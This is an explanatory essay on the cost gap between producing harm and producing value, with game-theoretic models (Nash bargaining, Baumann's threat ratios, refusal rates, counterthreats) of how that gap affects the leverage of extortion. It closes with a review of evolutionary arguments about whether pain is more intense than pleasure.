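# The cost gap between creating harm and creating value, and the leverage it gives to extortion

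## What the cost asymmetry is and why it matters for threats

Extortion is demanding payment for not doing harm. How much an extortionist can demand depends partly on how much the harm costs to inflict and how much the victim would give to avoid it. If a sum spent on harm did far more damage, in the victim's view, than the same sum spent on good could make up for, people willing to do harm would have a lasting advantage in bargaining with people who want to prevent it. Researchers who study the long-term future have asked whether such a gap exists, how large it is, and how much it would let a threatener take.

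Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If she never makes the threat, both keep their $10,000.

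If Bob is sure that Alice will press the button if he refuses, he does better to pay, because paying saves him $9,000. But once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing. Daniel Ellsberg described this as a built-in implausibility of threats in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. He argued that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to convince the victim that they will do something that looks irrational.

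Alice is the threatener here and Bob is the target. She threatens to create disvalue, which is whatever makes an outcome worse by someone's values, in this case Bob's. The harm need not fall on him or his property. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether groups with different moral views could bargain their way to a very good future, gives an example in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them, and he may hand over resources to stop her. The threatener's leverage is the payment that a threat can extract. If Bob refuses and Alice does what she threatened, the threat is called an executed threat.

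### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Extortion resembles trade. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that Alice and Bob are in effect haggling over a price for not pressing the button, and any price up to $10,000 leaves both of them better off than the button would. The difference lies in how the outcomes compare with what Baumann calls the default option, which he suggests defining as what someone would have done if they were only maximising their own utility. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave the target worse off than the default unless the target pays. Retaliation also hurts the other side, and usually the person retaliating, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act. Baumann thinks people accept retaliation and condemn extortion for practical reasons, because most people are better off in a society where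 cheats get punished and worse off in one where extortion works.

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* states the same idea as a set of conditions. The extorter must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, and the target must prefer the default to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than never having threatened. In ordinary negotiations each side also threatens to walk away, but Armstrong counts a threat as extortion only if carrying it out leaves the target worse off than the default. Alice's threat is extortion because carrying it out takes Bob from $10,000 to nothing. A shopkeeper who refuses to lower his price is not extorting the customer, because she leaves with the same money she came in with.

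People disagree about what the default is, and Armstrong thinks this is a key reason extortion is so hard to identify in real life. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them is blackmailing them. It is less clear whether it's blackmail if they merely happened to be in the background of another shot and he charges a fee to suppress it, or if he hangs around places where such couples meet because he couldn't make a living as a photographer otherwise.

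Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes that a threat is unlawfully coercive when it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have carried out the act if he could not have threatened it. Alice's threat is contrived, since without the chance of a payment she has no reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob. Whether the photographer's threat is contrived depends on whether he would have published anyway. Nobody can observe what he would have done, and he has a strong reason to lie about it, so the test probably narrows these disputes more often than it settles them.

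The default is easier to identify for threats of deliberate suffering than in most of Armstrong's examples. Hardly anyone except a sadist or someone seeking revenge would use their own resources to cause suffering for no further purpose. Anyone else who demands a fee not to cause it is making a highly contrived threat. Other cases are less clear. Baumann's example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. It technically extorts egoists who would otherwise have walked past, but most people are glad to have it.

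### Four ratios that are easy to confuse

The claim that harm is cheaper than good can mean at least four things.

- Making bad against making good: the disvalue that a unit of resources produces when someone spends it on harm, divided by the value it produces when someone spends it on good, with the target judging both. This is the cost ratio, *k*.
- Destroying against building: what it costs to build a thing, divided by what it costs to wreck it.
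- Attacking against defending: what a defender must spend to cancel one unit of an attacker's spending.
- The target's loss against the threatener's cost: what the target loses if the threatener carries out the threat, divided by what the threatener loses by doing so. Baumann calls this the threat ratio, *t*.

In the button example, *t* is 10,000 divided by 500, or 20. If Bob put $10,000 worth of work into earning his money, then building also costs twenty times as much as destroying. These two ratios can differ when Bob owns something other than cash. Suppose he has spent $10,000 on a garden that he wouldn't give up for $50,000, and Alice can poison it for $500. Building still costs twenty times as much as destroying, but Bob now stands to lose a hundred times what Alice does.

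The threat ratio is the one that bears directly on leverage, because it compares the losses that Alice and Bob have to weigh. Baumann defines *t* in units of utility and sets each person's utility to zero at the default. This fixes the starting point of each scale but not the size of its units, so the definition doesn't specify how many of Alice's units equal one of Bob's. The problem isn't apparent in the button case because both losses are given in dollars. A natural fix is to measure both losses in whatever Bob would pay with. His loss is then the most he would give to avoid the harm, and Alice's is the least she would accept as compensation for inflicting it.

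The other ratios matter because they affect this one. When *k* is high, Alice can produce a great deal that Bob hates while giving up little of what she wants. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni's survey of the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, raises one reason to expect a high *k*, which is that a utopia needs many desirable conditions to hold together, while a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. DiGiovanni also sees some hope in this, since a simple condition may be easier to prevent. The ratio can also differ between building something and running it. Simon Knutsson (2017) notes that even if machines could produce pleasure and pain equally efficiently once they were running, the machines for pain might still be cheaper or easier to create.

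The value of a threat also depends on what defence costs. If a $50 lock would protect Bob's money from the button, Alice's threat is worth very little to her, however lopsided the losses would be without it. If the lock costs $5,000, Bob would rather pay the $1,000, at least if he expects Alice to threaten him only once.

The threat ratio, *t*, depends partly on factors other than the cost of causing harm. Baumann gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to use it whenever Alice uses hers, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 in total and Bob $11,000 (Baumann lets him go into debt). The threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4, although Alice's button costs the same to use as before. Shared values have a similar effect. If Alice also dislikes cruelty to animals, mistreating them hurts her too. If it hurts her as much as it hurts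 Bob, *t* is 1 and the threat is hard to believe. So evidence that suffering takes few resources to produce does not by itself show that anyone can profit from threatening it.

### Why new suffering differs from destruction

Destroying something and creating new suffering can both hurt a target, but they scale differently. Alice's button can take only $10,000 from Bob, because that is all he has, so a second button or a million-dollar budget would add nothing to her threat. Engineered suffering, which someone deliberately produces in minds bred, kept or built for the purpose, has no such limit. If Alice can mistreat a hundred animals for $500, she can presumably mistreat about two hundred for $1,000, and Bob's loss keeps growing until her money runs out.

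Bob can't pay more than he owns, so the ransom is limited even when the threatened harm is not. If he refuses, the harm can therefore be many times larger than anything he could have paid.

The distinction is less clear at the extremes. If the threat is to destroy the entire future of a civilisation, the cap on destruction is so high that it may never matter. And on some moral views, more suffering stops making the world worse beyond some point, so for a target who holds such a view, the harm from new suffering is also capped.

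Moorhouse and MacAskill also find threats of specific harm more concerning than threats to destroy or withhold something valuable. Alice could threaten to wreck something Bob values, or to withhold something he values that she could produce at little cost to herself. They think a threatener can generally get more leverage at the same personal cost by threatening a specific harm, though they present this as an impression and give no calculation. The missing cap is one reason to agree with them, and a high *k* would be another. On the other side, they note that current law offers far fewer remedies against someone who threatens to withhold a large good.

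### From a blog comment to an argument about the future

The idea that people who want pleasure would attract threats of pain appeared in 2012 in the comments under Carl Shulman's blog post of that year, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who count only pleasure and pain. He asked them to imagine computing hardware that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called hedonium, and a painful counterpart, dolorium. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient. If so, the future looks good to such a utilitarian as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

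A reader using the name Hedonic Treader replied that the quantities of hedonium and dolorium would probably rise and fall together. Dolorium has no practical use unless somebody powerful minds it. In a future where powerful factions want hedonium, their rivals can demand a share of the resources in return for not making dolorium. In a future where nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, neither substance is likely to exist in quantity. This argument holds even if pain and pleasure take the same resources to produce, though a cost gap would make the situation worse.

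The next commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would really be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Nobody in the thread took this up, but it is the right question to ask if the costs are equal. Part of an answer is that Alice has to spend money to keep a promise once Bob accepts it, but she only has to spend money on a threat if he refuses to give in. However, her threats also give other people a reason to stop dealing with her or to punish her, which her promises don't.

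Thirteen years later, Moorhouse and MacAskill included the cost gap in a larger argument about trade between groups with different moral views. They are fairly hopeful about such trade, but they think threats could undermine that hope, because even a small risk of threats being carried out can cancel out much of the value that trade creates. This happens when bads weigh more heavily than goods, and they list several ways that could be so. A moral view might give suffering extra weight. It might count goods and bads separately, with a limit on how much good is possible but none on how much bad. Or, as an empirical matter, some bads might take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would compensate for them, which corresponds to a high *k*.

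Their arithmetic is short. Suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future loses two percentage points of its value: one because those resources produced nothing good, and one because the harm cancels some of the good produced elsewhere. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. In general, if a share *s* of resources goes into executed threats and everything else produces good at full efficiency, the net value is

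(1 − *s*) − *ks*,

which reaches zero when *k* equals (1 − *s*)/*s*. At 1% of resources the break-even ratio is 99. At 10% it is only 9. The factor of a hundred is an illustration and not an estimate, and the essay doesn't try to say what *k* actually is. The calculation is also generous to the future in one respect: if the remaining resources produce less good than they could, a smaller *k* is enough to cancel it.

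Threats can cause a loss of value even if none are carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources just by paying. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent could adopt an additional goal whose violation hurts nobody, such as preventing the creation of a certain kind of sphere, so that extortionists would target that goal instead of threatening to cause suffering. Baumann concedes that this would not prevent the loss of resources through payment. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that law would solve the problem either. Existing legal systems forbid many threats, but they don't draw the line in a way that rules out value-destroying ones, which suggests to them that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

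There is little literature behind all of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and they describe public writing on threats as very limited. They cite two existing discussions, Baumann's piece on surrogate goals and the preface to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. They think the scarcity is partly deliberate, because merely learning about threats can make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread what they find. If so, the lack of a published estimate of *k* is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

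## How cheap harm turns into bargaining power

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of Thomas Schelling's book on military strategy, *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. The strength of the defenders determines whether an army can take a city, but frightening the city into surrendering depends on what the inhabitants care about. One of Schelling's examples is Genghis Khan, who early in his career killed the people he defeated. Later he forced captives, including women, children and old men, to march in front of his army, so that they would be the first to die if anyone resisted.

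Schelling argues that hurting people gains nothing directly, so unless someone does it for sport or revenge, the purpose must be to influence somebody's behaviour. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," he writes. A threat works only if the victim's pain would give the threatener little or no satisfaction compared with what the victim could do for him, and if giving in is less bad for the victim than the pain. In the book's original preface, which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints, he remarks that $20 billion of nuclear weapons could destroy more than the same sum in foreign investment could build.

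Schelling's conditions describe when a threat can work. How much it can earn depends on how the two sides bargain and how often targets refuse. Apart from Nash's solution and Baumann's ratios, the formulas below are original derivations from simple assumptions. They all assume that utility is linear in resources, meaning each side values every dollar equally no matter how many it has.

### The most a target would pay

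Suppose Alice spends an amount *x* on harm. By the definition of the cost ratio, Bob minds this as much as losing *kx* of his own resources. If he is certain that she will do the harm unless he pays, and that she won't if he does, he is better off making any payment smaller than *kx*. So the most she can extract is

maximum payment = *kx*,

or everything Bob has, if that is less. With the button, *x* is $500 and *k* is 20, so the ceiling is $10,000. At exactly $10,000 Bob would be indifferent between paying and refusing, so Alice would have to ask for slightly less.

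The ceiling also depends on whether Bob has anything that Alice can use. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money and that Alice's button would annul it and erase his memory of it. Bob would hate this, but he can't give her his PhD, so she has nothing to gain by threatening him.

The cost ratio has the value of good in its denominator because Bob pays with resources he could have used for something else. Suppose Alice can mistreat a hundred animals for $500, and Bob knows a charity that saves an animal from equally bad treatment for $100. Stopping Alice is then worth at most $10,000 to him, so *k* is 20. If she asks for more, he does better to refuse and give the money to the charity, which will save more than a hundred animals elsewhere. If Bob then finds a charity that does the same work for $10 an animal, the most he will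 pay Alice falls to $1,000 and *k* falls to 2, even though her cruelty costs the same and is just as bad.

A target with excellent uses for its resources is therefore harder to extort than one that has run out of such uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention moral views that limit how much good is possible but not how much bad. For someone with such a view, extra resources become nearly worthless close to the limit, and *k* grows very large. A person who believes that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture may still have a moderate *k* if their money could prevent other torture.

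How much Bob should pay also depends on how far he expects payment to reduce the risk. Schelling stresses that a victim needs assurance that giving in will spare him, as well as a reason to fear refusing. If Bob thinks Alice will mistreat the animals with 60% probability if he refuses and 10% if he pays, paying reduces the risk by only 50 percentage points. With the $100 charity as his alternative, he should pay no more than $5,000. If Alice is known for taking the money and doing the harm anyway, she has no leverage, however little the harm costs her.

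### What haggling does to the price

Alice gets close to *kx* only if she can name a price that Bob must accept or reject, and Bob might prefer to haggle. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. In the first stage of his model, each side declares what it will do if the talks fail, and must carry this out if they do. In the second stage, they negotiate knowing these threats, and share the gains from avoiding failure according to principles of fairness.

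Nash's solution is simpler to calculate when the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit the method to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Let *s* be the largest total the two parties can obtain together, and let *d* be the first party's lead over the second if each cared only about coming out ahead. The first party then receives (*s* + *d*)/2 and the second receives (*s* − *d*)/2.

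Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them if nobody presses anything, so *s* is 20,000. If Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so *d* is 9,500. Alice should therefore end up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, which means he pays her $4,750. The longer route gives the same answer. Together they save $10,500 if she doesn't press the button, and splitting that equally adds $5,250 to what each would have had if she did, for totals of $14,750 and $5,250.

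In general, the target loses *kx* if the talks fail and the threatener loses *x*, so

transfer = (*kx* − *x*)/2 = (*k* − 1)*x*/2.

In this model, the payment is half the difference between the target's loss and the threatener's cost. Because Alice can't destroy more than Bob owns, she can earn at most $5,000 by threatening destruction, even if the button costs her nothing. She can earn more by threatening to cause new suffering.

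Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the major solutions to this kind of problem, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same result for two players who can make side payments and know each other's payoffs. So the figure of $4,750 doesn't depend on choosing Nash's solution over the others. It is a recommendation for a fair settlement, not a forecast. Kalai and Kalai don't claim to describe how people really bargain, and they note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have many equilibria, including theirs, which they consider natural.

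In one of their examples, the first player can do a favour by giving up $1 to make the second player $3 better off. The solution is for her to do it and for him to pay her $2, so that each gains $1. Now suppose that she could instead spend $1 to do him $3 of harm. By the formula above, he pays her $1 not to, which equals her profit from the favour. A threat and a favour with the same ratio of effect to cost are therefore equally profitable to the person who makes them. But the favour creates $2 of new value, while the threat only moves $1 from him to her.

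A threatener benefits when harm costs less to produce than good. If Alice can't provide good things for Bob more cheaply than he can get them himself, he has no reason to pay her a premium for them, so she makes no profit from favours. But if she can do twenty times as much harm as good per dollar, she can make $9.50 for every dollar she threatens to spend, and she doesn't have to spend that dollar if he agrees.

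### Why the models disagree when harm and good cost the same

At *k* = 1, Alice has to spend a dollar for every dollar of harm she does to Bob. She can still extract up to *x* if she makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, but in Nash's model she gets nothing.

The difference comes from what Alice has committed herself to. In the take-it-or-leave-it case, she has committed herself to both the harm and the price, so Bob can only compare the payment with his own loss. In Nash's model, she has committed herself to the harm but not to the price, so Bob can exploit the $500 she will lose if they fail to agree. In principle, he could demand that she pay him up to $500 for a deal. The possible deals therefore run from Alice paying Bob $500 to Bob paying Alice $10,000, and Nash's solution is the midpoint, where Bob pays $4,750. When both sides would lose the same amount, the midpoint is zero.

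Baumann considers a version in which Alice's button destroys all of her own $10,000 as well as Bob's. He thinks extortion probably wouldn't work then, because the threat wouldn't be credible, although he sees no fundamental obstacle to it. Alice also gets nothing from Bob under Nash's solution, but for a different reason. The solution assumes she would press the button, but Bob would lose no more than she would if the talks failed, so the threat gives her no advantage.

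An equal split is a strong assumption. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes that the two bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. Schelling (1980) objected to this kind of assumption, and titled one appendix of *The Strategy of Conflict* "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory". If Alice can make a binding demand before Bob can respond, the ceiling of *kx* is a better estimate of the transfer. If Bob commits to paying nothing before she makes her demand, she receives nothing. The Nash transfer is a reasonable middle figure when it isn't clear who can commit first.

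All of this assumes that threateners will carry out a failed threat even when doing so hurts them, and people often have good reason not to. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's original one.

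### What happens when some targets refuse

So far nobody has actually done any harm, because Bob always pays. In practice some targets refuse, and a threatener who carries out her threats has to bear the cost of each refusal. Let *q* be the probability that a target refuses, and *D* the payment that the threatener demands. She gains *D* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *x* with probability *q*, so she comes out ahead on average only if

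*D*/*x* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

Alice demands $1,000 and risks $500, so *D*/*x* is 2. Her threat pays on average as long as fewer than two thirds of targets refuse. If she demanded almost $10,000, it would pay until about 95% of them refused, provided the higher demand didn't itself make more of them refuse.

No sensible target pays more than *kx*, so *D*/*x* can't exceed *k*. Even the largest possible demand therefore loses money on average once *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is a refusal rate of 50% when *k* is 1 and about 99% when *k* is 100.

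A high *k* therefore allows extortion to remain profitable even if almost everyone refuses. Suppose Alice demands $4,750 from a series of people in Bob's position, and 90% of them refuse and lose everything they own. Averaged over all attempts, she makes $475 from the people who pay and loses $450 on those who don't, for a profit of $25 per attempt. Each attempt destroys $9,450 on average, including her costs. If each button cost her $5,000 to press, nobody would pay enough to make this profitable at that refusal rate.

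The refusal rate probably rises with the size of the demand, which makes asking for the maximum risky. Preparing a threat also takes time and may damage the threatener's reputation, as Baumann notes in a footnote to *Factors of extortion scenarios*. If preparation costs Alice $300 whether or not Bob pays, her $1,000 demand breaks even at a refusal rate of about 47% instead of 67%. Baumann warns that high preparation costs might also lead threateners to make bigger threats and demands to recover what they spent.

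### Baumann's three ratios

Baumann approaches the same question with three ratios, which compare what each side can gain or lose.

- *r*₁ is the threatener's gain if the target pays, divided by the threatener's loss if she has to carry out the threat. Alice stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, so *r*₁ is 2. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, it would be 0.2.
- *r*₂ is what the target loses by paying, divided by how much worse off he would be if he refused and she carried out the threat. Bob loses $1,000 by paying, and refusing would cost him another $9,000, so *r*₂ is about 0.11.
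- *t* is the threat ratio, which is 20 here.

(Baumann's first expression for *r*₁ has a stray minus sign, which would make the ratio negative. His simplified expression and his numbers are correct.)

As a rule of thumb, which he doesn't derive, he expects extortion to work well only if *r*₁ is greater than 1, *r*₂ is less than 1 and *t* is greater than 1. The formulas above help to explain these thresholds. When the threatener receives whatever the target pays, *r*₁ equals *D*/*x*, so *r*₁ > 1 is the break-even condition for a refusal rate of 50%. An *r*₁ of 0.12 is enough if Alice expects only one target in ten to refuse, but she needs more than 9 if she expects nine in ten to refuse.

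The second condition, *r*₂ < 1, means that the demand is less than half the harm. This is stricter than necessary for a target who considers only this one threat, since they would accept any demand up to the full harm. It makes more sense for a target who doubts that the threatener will follow through or worries that paying will attract other threateners.

The ratios are also less independent than they look. If every dollar that Bob pays goes to Alice, then

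*r*₂ = *r*₁/(*t* − *r*₁).

A larger demand therefore improves *r*₁ for Alice but worsens *r*₂, as the table shows for her $500 button. Baumann himself calculates *r*₂ for demands of $10 and $9,000.

| Alice's demand | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Refusal rate at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 67% |
| $4,750 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 90% |
| $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 95% |

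Bob would hardly notice a demand for $10, but Alice would be risking $500 for very little. A demand for $9,000 would be nearly as bad for Bob as the button, so he would have a reason to refuse and take the risk. Under Baumann's first two conditions, her demand must be between $500 and $5,000. More generally, it must be larger than *x* and smaller than *kx*/2, which is possible only if *k* is greater than 2. The third condition follows from the first two.

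Baumann leaves open what happens when the threatener can choose the size of the threat as well as the demand. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer. Suppose Alice wants $1,000 from Bob, and each dollar she spends does $20 of harm (*k* = 20). A threat to do $1,000 of harm would cost her $50 to carry out and would make Bob indifferent between paying and refusing. A larger threat makes him more likely to pay but costs her more if he refuses. If she threatens $2,000 of harm, at a cost of $100, refusing is twice as bad for him as paying, and she risks only a tenth of what she hopes to gain. Even when harm is cheap, then, a threatener who wants a modest payment has a reason to threaten modest harm, unless she expects a larger threat to make refusal much less likely.

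### How counterthreats change the price

Alice has less leverage if Bob can hurt her back. Suppose that his retaliation costs her *u* and himself *w*, and that he is certain to retaliate if she carries out her threat. Both amounts then add to what the parties lose when talks fail, and the Nash transfer becomes

(*kx* + *w* − *x* − *u*)/2.

When Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, failure to agree costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. That cuts the threat ratio from 20 to 4.4, but the transfer falls only from $4,750 to $4,250. Retaliation reduces the transfer by half the difference between what it costs Alice and what it costs Bob. If it cost each of them $2,000, the transfer would stay at $4,750.

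The effect on Alice's risk is much larger. She now risks $2,500 to gain $1,000, so *r*₁ falls from 2 to 0.4. Her demand used to be profitable unless more than two thirds of targets refused. With counterthreats like Bob's, it loses money if more than 29% refuse. Counterthreats therefore protect targets mainly when refusals are common. If Alice is sure that Bob will give in, his button gives him little protection and even makes him willing to pay slightly more, because he has committed himself to losing another $1,000 if he refuses.

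Schelling observed that opposing armies can cancel each other out but "pain and grief do not", so two sides that can't defeat each other may still both be able to hurt each other. He thought the prospect of retaliation affects whether a side is willing to inflict harm and whether its opponent believes it will. In Nash's model, the two threats do offset each other in setting the price. But if the talks fail, both sides suffer the full harm, and a strong counterthreat makes that outcome worse.

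Baumann's real-world example is the Cold War. Each superpower could do enormous damage to the other at little direct cost, so *t* was high, and any sum of money would have been trivial compared with the damage. But neither could sensibly say "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you", because it had so much to lose from retaliation.

Legal punishment similarly reduces bargaining power. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to any number of players and apply it to a regulator whose approval a large group needs to produce anything. If withholding approval costs the regulator nothing, the position is worth about 25% of everything the group could produce. If the regulator risks a punishment whose expected cost is a fraction *c* of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². An expected punishment equal to half the lost output therefore cuts the regulator's share from 25%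 to about 6%.

In the same example, the large group gives up only a quarter of what it has under Nash's solution, while a single target facing a free threat to destroy everything would give up half. This lends some support to an idea in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which suggests that Bob might protect himself by splitting into many agents. Baumann isn't confident that this would work, because a threatener could then target the agents one at a time unless they coordinated. The regulator example doesn't settle that question, because the regulator's refusal affects everyone at once.

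Additional threateners can make extortion worse. Kohlberg and Neyman find that if a group needs approval from two regulators, the two positions together are worth 42% of the output. If approval from either one is enough, they are worth only 8.5%, because neither regulator can block production alone. Most threats of harm resemble the case where both must approve. For example, paying one person not to mistreat animals does not stop the next person from threatening to do so.

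### How a small threatener could claim everything

Suppose Alice holds 2% of the world's resources, Bob holds the other 98%, and *k* is 99. Alice declares that unless they reach an agreement, she will spend everything she has on whatever Bob most wants to prevent. This would be as bad for him as losing 198% of the world's resources. The Nash transfer is (99 − 1) × 2%/2, or 98% of the world's resources, which is everything Bob owns.

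Bob ends up with nothing, but he would consider failing to reach a deal worse. He would then keep his 98% and the good it could do, but there would be about twice as much harm as good. In general, a threatener can claim everything in the Nash model if she holds 2/(*k* + 1) of all resources. If she can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, she needs only half that share, or 1% at *k* = 99.

| *k* | Most that a $500 threat can extract | Nash transfer for a $500 threat | Refusal rate above which no demand pays | Share needed to claim everything (Nash) |
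|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $0 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | $10,000 | $4,750 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99 | $49,500 | $24,500 | 99% | 2% |

The table assumes that the target has enough to pay and that the harm has no cap. Leverage becomes substantial well before *k* reaches 99. At *k* = 3, the Nash transfer equals what the threatener would have spent on the harm, so someone who threatens to spend everything they own can double their wealth.

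The result for the 2% holder needs several assumptions, and some of them are very doubtful.

- The harm must keep getting worse in proportion to spending. A threat to destroy Bob's property can't do this, and the Nash transfer for destruction is never more than half of what he owns.
- Bob must value his last dollar no more than his first. Real people and institutions would pay first out of whatever they need least, and would resist far harder as the demand approached everything they had.
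- Alice must be able to commit herself to spending all her resources on something she doesn't want, and Bob must believe her.
- Bob must have no way to defend himself, seize her resources or hurt her back. If he could harm her at the same ratio of 99, he would have 49 times as much to spend on it as she does, and she would be the one paying.
- She must be the only threatener. Bob can't give everything he owns to two people.
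- They must be able to make an agreement that both will keep. Once Bob has handed over 98% of the world, he has no means of holding Alice to her side of it.

The fourth assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Someone with 98% of all resources could normally stop someone with 2% from doing much, unless the harm was very easy to hide or the law protected the poorer person. Bob may also be unable to retaliate in kind. If Alice cares only about acquiring resources and Bob cares about suffering, she can create what he hates at a ratio of 99, while he can only destroy what she owns.

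The fifth assumption also matters, because if 2% of resources were enough to gain everything, others would make threats too. Baumann considers an auction in which several extortionists threaten the same person and try to outdo each other. The target couldn't satisfy them all, so some of the threats would be more likely to end in harm. He tentatively thinks such auctions wouldn't work very well, since each additional threat gives the target more reason to refuse everyone.

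## Why evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure

Nobody has measured *k*, but the way animals feel pain and pleasure is one reason to expect it to be high. Burning an animal takes only a match, and it is hard to think of anything equally quick that would make the animal as happy as the burn makes it miserable. Several writers have tried to explain this difference through evolution. Their arguments support three claims that people often confuse.

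- Frequency: over all their lives added up, animals suffer more than they enjoy themselves.
- Intensity: the worst pain is stronger than the best pleasure.
- Ease: making an animal suffer badly takes less time, money or skill than making it very happy.

These claims affect a threatener in different ways. Suppose Bob thinks one hour of the worst mistreatment is as bad as ten hours of the best life are good, and Alice can inflict that hour for a fifth of what it would cost Bob to provide an hour of the best life. With these invented numbers, *k* is 10 (for intensity) × 5 (for ease), or 50. How often animals suffer in nature doesn't affect *k*.

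The gap between the worst pain and the best pleasure matters only if Bob would otherwise spend his money on making someone happy. If he would give it to a charity that saves animals from equally bad treatment, as in the earlier example, *k* depends only on what such treatment costs to prevent and to inflict. How easily Alice can cause suffering matters whatever Bob would do with his money.

### What an animal can lose or gain in a moment

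Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 post on hedonium and dolorium that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric* (Tomasik 2015) restates the argument in terms of single events. The worst event for the spread of an animal's genes is the loss of all its future offspring at once. The best is a chance of starting one pregnancy, or a sudden gain in status that may attract mates later. If an animal can expect to raise four more young, a fatal bite eliminates all four, while one mating adds a fraction of that number. So if feelings steer behaviour and are stronger when the stakes are higher, the worst pains should be stronger than the best pleasures.

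In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding questions whether the largest loss exceeds the largest gain. An animal can't lose more than all its expected offspring, but one that wins great power might have many times the usual number. If one male in ten in some species fathered forty young and the rest fathered none, a young male could expect four on average. He would lose those four by dying, but gain 36 by becoming one of the males that mate.

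Vinding largely rejects the objection. Fathering that many young takes continual effort, so each success adds little, while a single death prevents all later successes. The male in the example also has forty young to lose once he has won, more than the 36 he gained by winning, so the largest loss is still bigger than the largest gain. But that difference is small compared with the difference between a lifetime's offspring and a single mating, so the argument is weaker for species in which one victory can determine how many young a male ever fathers.

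A second problem is that stakes determine how far apart two feelings are, but not which is bad. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering cites Tomasik's earlier result that, for simple learning programs with a fixed lifespan, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best course of action. In principle, then, an animal might avoid fire because touching it felt a little less blissful than everything else.

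The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, asks why a starving animal doesn't just feel less enjoyment than one that is eating. He answers that feelings use up energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the one before, so rewarding the right action and punishing the wrong one usually takes less than doubling the reward. This would also explain why most moments feel neutral. The Reducing Suffering essay adds that if one set of neurons signalled everything from agony to bliss by its firing rate, it would have to fire at a middling rate all day to leave room to signal pain. Separate systems for pleasure and pain can stay quiet until something happens. If ordinary life feels neutral for reasons like these, a bigger loss does call for a stronger bad feeling, and the argument from stakes works again.

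The argument from stakes also assumes that pleasure draws animals towards gains. Vinding suggests that desire could do this instead. A hungry animal feels discomfort, which eating relieves, and it may never feel anything better than the contentment that follows. On that view, the strength of an animal's longing for a mate is not evidence of how much pleasure mating brings. Vinding also doubts that pain and pleasure have intensities measurable on a common scale. If he is right, the argument from stakes fails, but that does little to help the intensity claim, because there may be no great pleasures to compare with great pains. A target who accepts this view will mostly want to spend money on relieving suffering, and in that case intensity cancels out.

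Some early experiments suggested that punishment teaches faster than reward, which would be another reason for pain to be strong. The Reducing Suffering essay quotes a review of experiments in which rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. This is probably because, with only two options, learning that one is wrong also reveals that the other is right. A study of human learners with four categories found no difference. Wild animals usually have many more than two options, so the rat experiments give little support to the claim that pain is stronger than pleasure.

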